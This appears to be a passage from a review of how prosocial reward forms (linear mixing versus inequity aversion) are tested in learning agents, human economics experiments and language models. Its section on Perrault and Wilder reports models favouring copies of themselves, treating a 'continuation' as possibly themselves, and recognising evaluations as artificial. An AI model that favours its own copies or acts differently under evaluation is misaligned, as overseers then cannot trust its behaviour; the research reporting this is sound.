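*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) bases its simplest environment on experiments in which capuchin monkeys passed food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and can eat it or pass it to the other, the Partner, which depends on what it receives. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step unless the agent eats. An episode ends when either agent has had low energy for ten consecutive steps.

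The experiment compares four conditions. The Possessor either has no information about its Partner, observes the Partner's energy, has its drive coupled to the Partner's, or has both the observation and the coupling. Yoshida and Man describe the coupling as a link between internal states, but their formula adds drives:

$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

This is linear mixing with w = 1/3. The extended study, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), uses the same formula.

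Only the coupled Possessors learned to keep both agents alive. Those that observed their Partner's energy without being coupled to it rarely passed food, and their episodes stayed short. Coupled Possessors that could also see the Partner's energy passed food more selectively than those that could not, which passed it often whether or not the Partner needed it.

The payoffs explain why observation alone didn't help. Low energy adds 2.94 to an agent's drive. A Possessor with high energy that passes food to a hungry Partner has a 10% risk of becoming low itself, which raises its expected drive by 0.29. Without coupling, it gains nothing from passing, so Yoshida and Man could show in advance that eating is always best for it. With a coupling factor of 0.5, it gains 1.47 from the Partner's recovery. Over a single step, any factor above 0.1 would make passing worthwhile here. The experiments used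 only 0.5, so they don't locate a threshold.

The same pattern appeared in two larger environments. In the first, the Possessor fetches food from one end of a five-cell track and carries it to a Partner stuck at the other. In the second, both agents move around a field, and an agent becomes immobile if its energy falls below −0.7 or it has an accident. Uncoupled agents did not learn to help, even though in the second environment a partner they kept alive might later rescue them. Accidents happen to each agent only about once in 2,000 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99, rewards more than a few hundred steps away count for almost nothing.

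In the extended study, the Possessor has to infer its Partner's energy. A fixed network turns each agent's energy into five visible numbers that stand for an emotional expression. The Possessor learns to recover its own energy from its own expression, and then applies the same decoder to its Partner. Like the self-referenced estimates of Mohamed and colleagues, this works only if the agents are alike. The table shows how many steps both agents survived on the track, with 95% confidence intervals from 20 runs:

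| Use of the decoded energy | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observed only | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupled only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Observed and coupled | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

An agent on the track uses 0.003 energy per step and dies when its energy reaches −1, so a Partner that started at the set point and never ate would last 333 steps. Observation alone therefore did almost nothing to prolong the Partner's survival.

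Coupling through an untrained decoder did surprisingly well. A random decoder's output still changes with the Partner's energy, so feeding the Partner may lower the estimated drive by chance in some runs. The wide intervals fit this explanation, but Yoshida and Man do not settle the question.

### Coupled deficits in a hand-built controller

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, tried to reproduce this contrast in a system small enough to inspect completely. The system extends the single-agent controller from Sanyal's earlier *ReCoN-Ipsundrum* (2026). The agents don't learn. A fixed planner simulates possible actions and chooses the one whose predicted internal state scores highest. The score rises with valence, which measures how close the agent is to its set point. It falls with sensory salience, the remaining deficit, and arousal, which grows with prediction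 errors and bodily demands.

Here the coupling comes before the scoring. The controller adds the two agents' deficits,

$$d = d_{\text{self}} + \lambda\,d_{\text{other}},$$

and then computes valence and arousal from the result. (λ is again the factor on the other's term, so w = λ/(1 + λ).)

In the simplest task, the agent has an energy of 0.55, its partner has 0.20, and there is one item of food. Eating leaves the agent at 0.79 and the partner at 0.19, while passing leaves them at 0.54 and 0.44. An exact calculation shows that the agent switches from eating to passing at λ ≈ 0.91, or w ≈ 0.48. The food is worth 0.25 to either of them, so an agent that just added energies would switch at λ = 1.

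Sanyal argues that the coupling is more than a relabelled social reward, because the partner's state changes the agent's own regulation and the score has no separate term for the partner's welfare. But the score subtracts 0.4 times the coupled deficit, which equals 0.4 times the agent's own deficit plus 0.4λ times its partner's. Because that part is a weighted sum, the coupling can differ from linear mixing only through the non-linear steps that follow.

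The published scores suggest that those steps matter. The score for passing is 0.400 lower than the score for eating at λ = 0 and 0.077 higher at λ = 0.95. If the score were the agent's own score plus λ times a separate score for its partner, this difference would change linearly with λ and reach zero at about 0.80, but the actual switch comes at 0.91. Sanyal's coupling is therefore structural, though no experiment compares it with a version that scores the agents separately and adds the results.

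In a second task, the agent must fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it past a hazard to its partner at the other end. Coupled agents delivered the food at step 9, which raised the partner's final energy from 0.02 to 0.27 and lowered the agent's own from 0.745 to 0.605. Agents that had access to the partner's state but no coupling behaved exactly like agents without access. This was inevitable because the partner's state does not affect the score at λ = 0. Sanyal acknowledges that richer systems might help from observation alone.

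Sanyal also disabled parts of the controller, as in lesion studies of the brain. Helping continued after a sham lesion, which changed nothing relevant, but stopped in both tasks when Sanyal turned off the coupling or gave it an incorrect value for the partner's energy. The planner and available actions stayed the same, so helping in this controller depends on accurate information passing through the coupling.

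In the corridor, agents that used little energy helped at every tested coupling strength λ from 0.25 to 1, but agents that used more didn't help at any tested value. The higher settings changed the energy used to live, the energy used to move and the value of food together, so the experiment doesn't show which change prevented helping.

Sanyal, an independent researcher working alone, demonstrated this in two toy worlds with passive partners. Sanyal ran each condition under 64 seed settings, but the tasks are deterministic and every repeat gave the same result. The runs show that the outcomes are reproducible, but not how often coupling would work in other environments or with agents that learn.

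### Predicting a partner and valuing its outcomes

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) separates knowledge of a partner from concern for it in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. An active inference agent chooses actions that minimise expected free energy, which combines how far it expects outcomes to fall short of its preferences with how much it expects to learn. In these experiments, the first part is the negative of the expected payoff. The agent weights its own expected payoff by 1 − λ and its partner's by λ, which is linear mixing with λ = w.

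The one-shot thresholds for this game are 0.2 against a defector and 0.4 against a cooperator. When both agents had the same λ and inferred each other's traits from past actions, they cooperated with each other in 20% of rounds at λ = 0.3, 53% at 0.4 and 83% at 0.5. The rise is gradual because the agents choose with some randomness.

A formula in the paper gives a point of indifference of 0.42 for agents without this inference, slightly above the one-shot threshold. The value is higher because the formula assumes that a partner cooperates with a probability of 88.1% if the agent cooperates and 99.8% if the agent defects, which makes defecting more attractive. This assumption is odd for a game in which both players move at once. With randomness included, the formula predicts that cooperation rises most steeply at 0.451.

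Two other results seem to contradict each other. In both, the partner has λ = 0.7 and the agent does not learn about it. One analysis has the pair cooperating in 49% of rounds when the agent's λ is 0.2, and the other in only 1.8%. The agents' choice rule offers an explanation. An agent cooperates with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-4\Delta}},$$

where Δ is the advantage of cooperating and 4 is the paper's usual setting for precision. At λ = 0.2, the rule gives 50% for an agent that expects a defector and 1.8% for one that expects a cooperator. It also matches the neighbouring results in both analyses. The agents probably had different expectations of the same partner, and each analysis found one of the two thresholds of linear mixing.

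Albarracin and colleagues compared three kinds of agent to separate the effects of prediction and concern. Pairs of selfish agents never cooperated, even when they inferred their partner's traits. Pairs that made the same inferences but had λ = 0.6 cooperated in 95% of rounds.

Prediction could do little to help in this comparison because the agents planned only one step ahead. Over a single step, a selfish agent earns more by defecting, whatever it predicts its partner will do. Prediction becomes useful when an agent plans further ahead and its partner responds to what it does. Against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's previous move, agents with λ = 0.3 cooperated in 47% of rounds when they planned one step ahead and 95% when they planned two. Given the game's payoffs, even a selfish agent should cooperate with tit-for-tat when it plans two steps ahead. If tit-for-tat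 is about to cooperate, cooperating now and defecting next earns 3 + 5 = 8, while defecting twice earns 5 + 1 = 6. The study does not report a test of selfish agents planning two steps ahead against tit-for-tat.

Fixed concern also left agents open to exploitation. Against a partner that always defected, an agent with λ = 0.6 kept cooperating and earned nothing, although it predicted the defections almost perfectly. This follows from linear mixing because 0.6 is well above the threshold for cooperating with a defector, whereas an inequity-averse agent would have defected.

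Albarracin and colleagues also tried negative weights. Agents that valued their partner's losses defected together in every round, but selfish agents already did so in 99.9% of rounds. A negative weight on the partner only strengthens the selfish agents' preference for defection, so one cannot tell spite from indifference by how agents behave in this game. Agents with a negative weight on their own payoff and a positive one on their partner's always cooperated, while the most cooperative pair with non-negative weights cooperated 98.3% of the time.

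## Inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour

In the experiments so far, researchers chose each agent's reward and then observed what it did. Often, though, someone sees an agent share or cooperate and wants to know which reward would explain it. This is harder because a linear mixer and an inequity-averse agent can make the same choices.

### Games that separate the models and games that don't

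Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010), in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, had the same students play four games and analysed the choices of 61 students. In a modified dictator game, each student made 21 choices between keeping £20 while the other person got nothing, and both getting the same amount, which ranged from £0 to £20. An inequity-averse person values the first option at 20 − 20β and a linear mixer values it at 20 − 20w, so the two models predict the same 21 choices if w = β. A student who switches to equal amounts at £11, roughly the average switching point, could have either a β or a w between 0.45 and 0.5. Both models fit these choices perfectly because the student choosing can never get less than the other person.

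The other games do distinguish them. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split £20, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. A linear mixer with a positive w accepts any positive offer, since rejecting it costs both players money. Yet the published distribution of α implies that about 69% of the students rejected £4, which would require a w below −1/3. All but six students had shown a positive w in the dictator game, so at least 36 of the 61 would need a positive w in that game and a negative w in the ultimatum game.

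The third game was a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 17, R = 14, P = 10 and S = 7, in which one player moved first and the other replied. Greed (T − R) and fear (P − S) are both 3 and the gap (T − S) is 10, so a linear mixer moving second always cooperates if w is above 0.3 and always defects if w is below 0.3. But 38% of the students cooperated after cooperation and only 6% after defection, so at least 32% were conditional cooperators, who cooperated only if the first player had. Inequity aversion predicts this behaviour for anyone with β above 0.3, but reciprocity could also explain it.

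Inequity aversion also predicted individuals poorly. In the fourth game, a public goods game for two, each £1 contributed paid £0.70 to each player, so it cost the giver £0.30. Both models therefore predict no contribution from anyone whose w or β is below 0.3. Based on the dictator game, 20 students were below that threshold, but 13 of them contributed. The prediction looks accurate only for the group as a whole, in which 17 students contributed nothing. Above the threshold, a linear mixer should contribute all £10, but only 8 of the 41 students there did. An inequity-averse person above the threshold may contribute any amount, depending on what they expect from the other player. Linear mixing did worse in this game, partly because inequity aversion ruled out so little.

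### Inferring altruism from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning takes recorded behaviour, called demonstrations, and tries to find a reward under which that behaviour is close to optimal. Usually more than one reward fits. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that one fixed pair of policies can contain too little information to recover a reward, even one that only has to lead to the same best responses.

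Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to recover two things at once: what each agent wants for itself (its intrinsic reward, $r_i$) and how much it cares about others (its altruism level, $\lambda_i$). They assume that an agent in a group of n acts on

$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k.$$

This is linear mixing with w = λ/(1 + λ), for λ > −1. They also assume that agents know each other's intrinsic rewards and have the same altruism level towards every partner.

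A cook who keeps delivering soup may enjoy delivering it, or may care about a partner who wants it delivered, and records of this one pair may fit both explanations. If the cook then works with someone who doesn't care about deliveries, the cook will continue if they enjoy delivering and stop if they only wanted to please the first partner.

Knowing the altruism levels would not be enough to recover the intrinsic rewards from a single group, because a designer can add a bonus for entering a state and an equivalent penalty for leaving it without changing the agent's policy. Observing the agents in several groups helps because new partners change the consequences of each action, which rules out rewards that fit only the first group. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if each agent appears in two groups with sufficiently different dynamics, the data determine every altruism level exactly and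 every intrinsic reward up to a constant. One extra agent makes enough groups possible. In a two-player game, for example, three agents can form three pairs. The proof assumes that the agents play a particular noisy equilibrium, and Villin and Dimitrakakis say that the condition on the dynamics is hard to check in practice.

Their main method does not assume that equilibrium. It first estimates which policies could have produced the demonstrations, then favours rewards under which those policies are nearly optimal. A second, direct method assumes the equilibrium and evaluates rewards by how well they explain the demonstrations. The table shows errors in the estimated altruism levels for random three-player games with 512 states. Random guessing would produce an error of 1.

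| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Direct method | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL (an earlier method) | not tested | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL (an earlier method) | not tested | 3.313 |

All methods had the same total amount of data. The main method did much better with several groups, while the direct method did well with only one group. The direct method's assumption was correct in this experiment because Villin and Dimitrakakis generated the demonstrations from the equilibrium it assumes. The direct method became less reliable in four-player games. The earlier methods used only one group, so the right-hand column is the fairest comparison for them.

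Villin and Dimitrakakis also used a small kitchen based on the video game Overcooked. Three simulated chefs worked in pairs. One was rewarded for delivering, one for cooking, and one for both, and all were selfish or slightly hostile, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. From these demonstrations, Villin and Dimitrakakis inferred the chefs' intrinsic rewards and built new partners with altruism levels from −8 to 8. With data from all three pairs, the partners behaved almost exactly like partners built from the true rewards. On the same scale, the error in the chef's resulting return was 0.025, compared with 0.330 when they used data from one pair and 0.450 for MAMQL. Raising the intended altruism of MAMQL's partners did not help the chefs and sometimes hurt them, because a partner that tries to help can do harm if it values the wrong outcomes for the other agent.

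These results show that researchers can infer the weight in a weighted sum by observing several groups, but not whether a weighted sum is the right model. The method would return an altruism level even for an inequity-averse agent. With β = 0.5 and α = 1, such an agent acts as if λ were 1 when it is ahead and −0.5 when it is behind, so a single estimate would depend on how often it was ahead or behind in the demonstrations. To test linearity, researchers would have to compare how well the weighted sum and other reward forms predict behaviour in new groups. For future work, Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest letting altruism depend on the state and past actions, which would make the reward structural.

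### The price of giving

Economists have tested the form of people's preferences more directly. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous person. A token was worth between 1 and 4 points, often more to one person than the other, and each point was worth 10 cents. The price of giving, meaning the points a student gave up for each point the other person gained, ranged from 1/4 to 4. Most students made eight such choices and the rest made eleven.

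Changing the price separates preferences that would look alike at a single price. With 40 tokens to divide, three kinds of people would pass these numbers of tokens:

| Preference | Price 1/3 | Price 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 |
| Maximises the sum (w = 1/2) | 40 | 0 |
| Equalises payoffs | 10 | 30 |

Someone who equalises payoffs passes *more* tokens when giving is expensive, because the other person then needs more tokens to catch up. A linear mixer passes everything if the price of giving is below w/(1 − w) and nothing if it is above, so a higher price never makes it pass more.

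Andreoni and Miller found that 22.7% of the students were perfectly selfish, 14.2% always equalised payoffs and 6.2% always maximised the sum. After they assigned the rest to the nearest type, the shares were 47.2%, 30.4% and 22.4%. Linear mixing fits both selfish and sum-maximising choices, so it exactly describes 29% of the students, about twice the share who always equalised payoffs.

The wider classification is weaker evidence about linear mixing, because its types include only two of the possible weights. A linear mixer with w = 0.3, for example, gives only when the price is below 0.43, so it would probably count as nearly selfish. Andreoni and Miller also fitted CES functions to the students who didn't match a type exactly. The group estimates of ρ were 0.62 for the nearly selfish, 0.67 for the near sum-maximisers and −0.35 for the near equalisers. If linear mixers in a group have different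 weights, however, they stop giving at different prices, so their average giving falls gradually as the price rises. A CES function fitted to that average could have a ρ below 1 even if every individual had a ρ of 1.

The shares also vary between samples. Xue and Ohtsubo (2020), in *Altruistic Preferences in the Dictator Game*, repeated the experiment with Japanese students. With small stakes, 72.7% were closest to equalising, 15.6% to selfish and 11.7% to sum-maximising. In a second study with larger stakes, the shares were 50.0%, 32.8% and 17.2%. The two studies used different students, so the stakes may not explain the whole difference.

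In another task, Andreoni and Miller tested whether 34 students behaved differently when they were ahead than when they were behind. The division of tokens was fixed, and students chose how much each token was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. Lowering the value reduced both people's payoffs and the gap between them. Seven students lowered it when they had 10 tokens and the other person had 130, but only one did when the positions were reversed. A linear mixer with a positive weight on the other person's payoff would never lower the value.

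Standard inequity aversion doesn't fit these choices well either. With 10 tokens against 130, the student's utility is the token value times (10 − 120α), so anyone with α above 1/12 should choose zero. Only one student ever did, across all versions of the task, but most of the students in Blanco and colleagues' ultimatum game had an α of at least 0.4. The two samples differ, but a likely reason for the gap is that people who reject a low offer are reacting to the person who made it, whereas nobody had chosen the unequal division in the token task.

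### Concern for others and instrumental reasons

An agent may also help because it expects something in return. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) tries to separate such instrumental reasons from concern for others in language models. In its simulation, a model earns credits by completing tasks and pays 10 credits per round to keep running. The model chooses between options that give different tasks and credits to itself and another model.

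They propose four kinds of experiment:

- Change whether future partners will see the model's choice. If the model then helps more, reputation is part of the reason.
- Offer the other model tasks it prefers instead of credits, which it could use for other purposes. Giving up one's own preferred tasks is then better evidence of concern.
- Change how the other model is described without changing how useful it is to help it. A change in behaviour then points to concern for others.
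- Change how useful it is to help the other model. If behaviour stays the same, instrumental reasons probably matter little.

GPT-5.6 Sol valued another model's credits as much as its own when the prompt called that model its "continuation" or its "fork", or gave it similar goals. Under linear mixing, this corresponds to w = 1/2. It often accepted shutdown so that its "continuation" could gain 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a "fork", although the two descriptions were otherwise identical. Perrault and Wilder interpret this as concern that depends on closeness. The model may also have treated the continuation as itself, and they note that the boundary between self and other is unclear for such systems. GPT-5.6 Sol gave more to other models when future partners could see its choices, so reputation also mattered. GLM 5.3 showed a similar mixture of motives.

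Claude Fable 5.1 valued almost every other model's credits as highly as its own, and making its choices public changed little. Perrault and Wilder conclude that its cooperation was mostly non-instrumental. But when the prompt described a repeated evaluation scored on average credits, it favoured copies of itself, which is a good strategy if copies make the same choices.

They warn that the prompt can greatly change how current models behave, so these results may not carry over to other settings. Some models also recognised that the situation was artificial. GLM 5.3 mentioned this possibility in 19% of responses even before the prompt described an evaluation.

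The experiments focus more on why a model helps than on the form of its preference. An exchange rate between a model's own credits and others' credits summarises the preference as a weighted sum. Perrault and Wilder also varied both models' starting balances, so their design could show whether the exchange rate changes when a model is ahead or behind. However, they group the rates they report by type of partner.

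### A test that would tell the models apart

A better test would use situations in which the models predict different choices. The table compares a linear mixer with w = 0.45 and an inequity-averse agent with β = 0.45 and α = 0.5. The dilemma has T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and the agent chooses after seeing its partner's move.

| Choice | Linear mixer | Inequity-averse agent |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 20, or both get 12 | Both get 12 | Both get 12 |
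| Reply to a cooperator | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Give at a price of 2 | Gives nothing | Gives nothing |
| Reply to a defector | Cooperates | Defects |
| Give at a price of 1/2 | Gives everything | Gives a third of its tokens |
| Cut both payoffs when far behind | Refuses | Cuts them to zero |

Repeating the first three choices thousands of times would not distinguish the agents. Replies to a defector are informative here because no fixed weight produces conditional cooperation when greed exceeds fear. If the agent already knows the partner's move when it replies, its expectations about that move also can't affect its choice. To rule out reciprocity, the experimenter could choose the partner's move at random and tell the agent so.

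Allocation choices would show how the weight on another person's payoff changes with the amount someone must give up to help and with whether they are ahead or behind. Charness and Rabin's model, which *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) summarises, allows one weight when a person is ahead and another when they are behind. Linear mixing is the special case in which the two weights are equal, while inequity aversion makes the weight negative when the person is behind. Researchers could estimate both weights and check whether they differ. A model with two weights will always fit the original data at least as well as a model with one, so the comparison should use games that were not used for fitting.

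Agents trained by reinforcement learning need further controls. A policy trained in Harvest can't be used to make an allocation choice, so researchers would have to train a separate policy for each game, using the same reward with the same parameters. Each reward form should be tried with the same number of settings, enter learning at the same point and compare outcomes over the same period. Timing matters because Hughes and colleagues found that inequity aversion lost its benefit when its penalties came late. A control that only rescales an agent's own reward would show which effects come from reward size alone. Since researchers know a trained agent's true reward, they could also check whether the inference procedure recovers it before applying the procedure to people or language models.

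Existing studies meet parts of this design. Andreoni and Miller varied the price and placed students both ahead and behind. They also used their estimates to predict results in other experiments, including a Prisoner's Dilemma where they predicted 6% to 22% cooperation and the actual rate was 20%. But those predictions were for group averages, and a model can predict the average well while predicting individuals' behaviour poorly, as in the public goods game. Blanco and colleagues tested individuals across games, and the two models make different predictions in their dilemma, but they did not fit a linear mixer for comparison.

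Among the learning experiments, Wei and colleagues' experiment on ρ comes closest to meeting the conditions on timing and entry point, but their main comparison doesn't meet the tuning condition. Mohamed and colleagues tuned each kind of learner and included a rescaling control, and their test with unequal apple values is a limited test on a new game. Neither study included allocation choices at different prices or used parameters estimated in one game to predict agents' behaviour in another.
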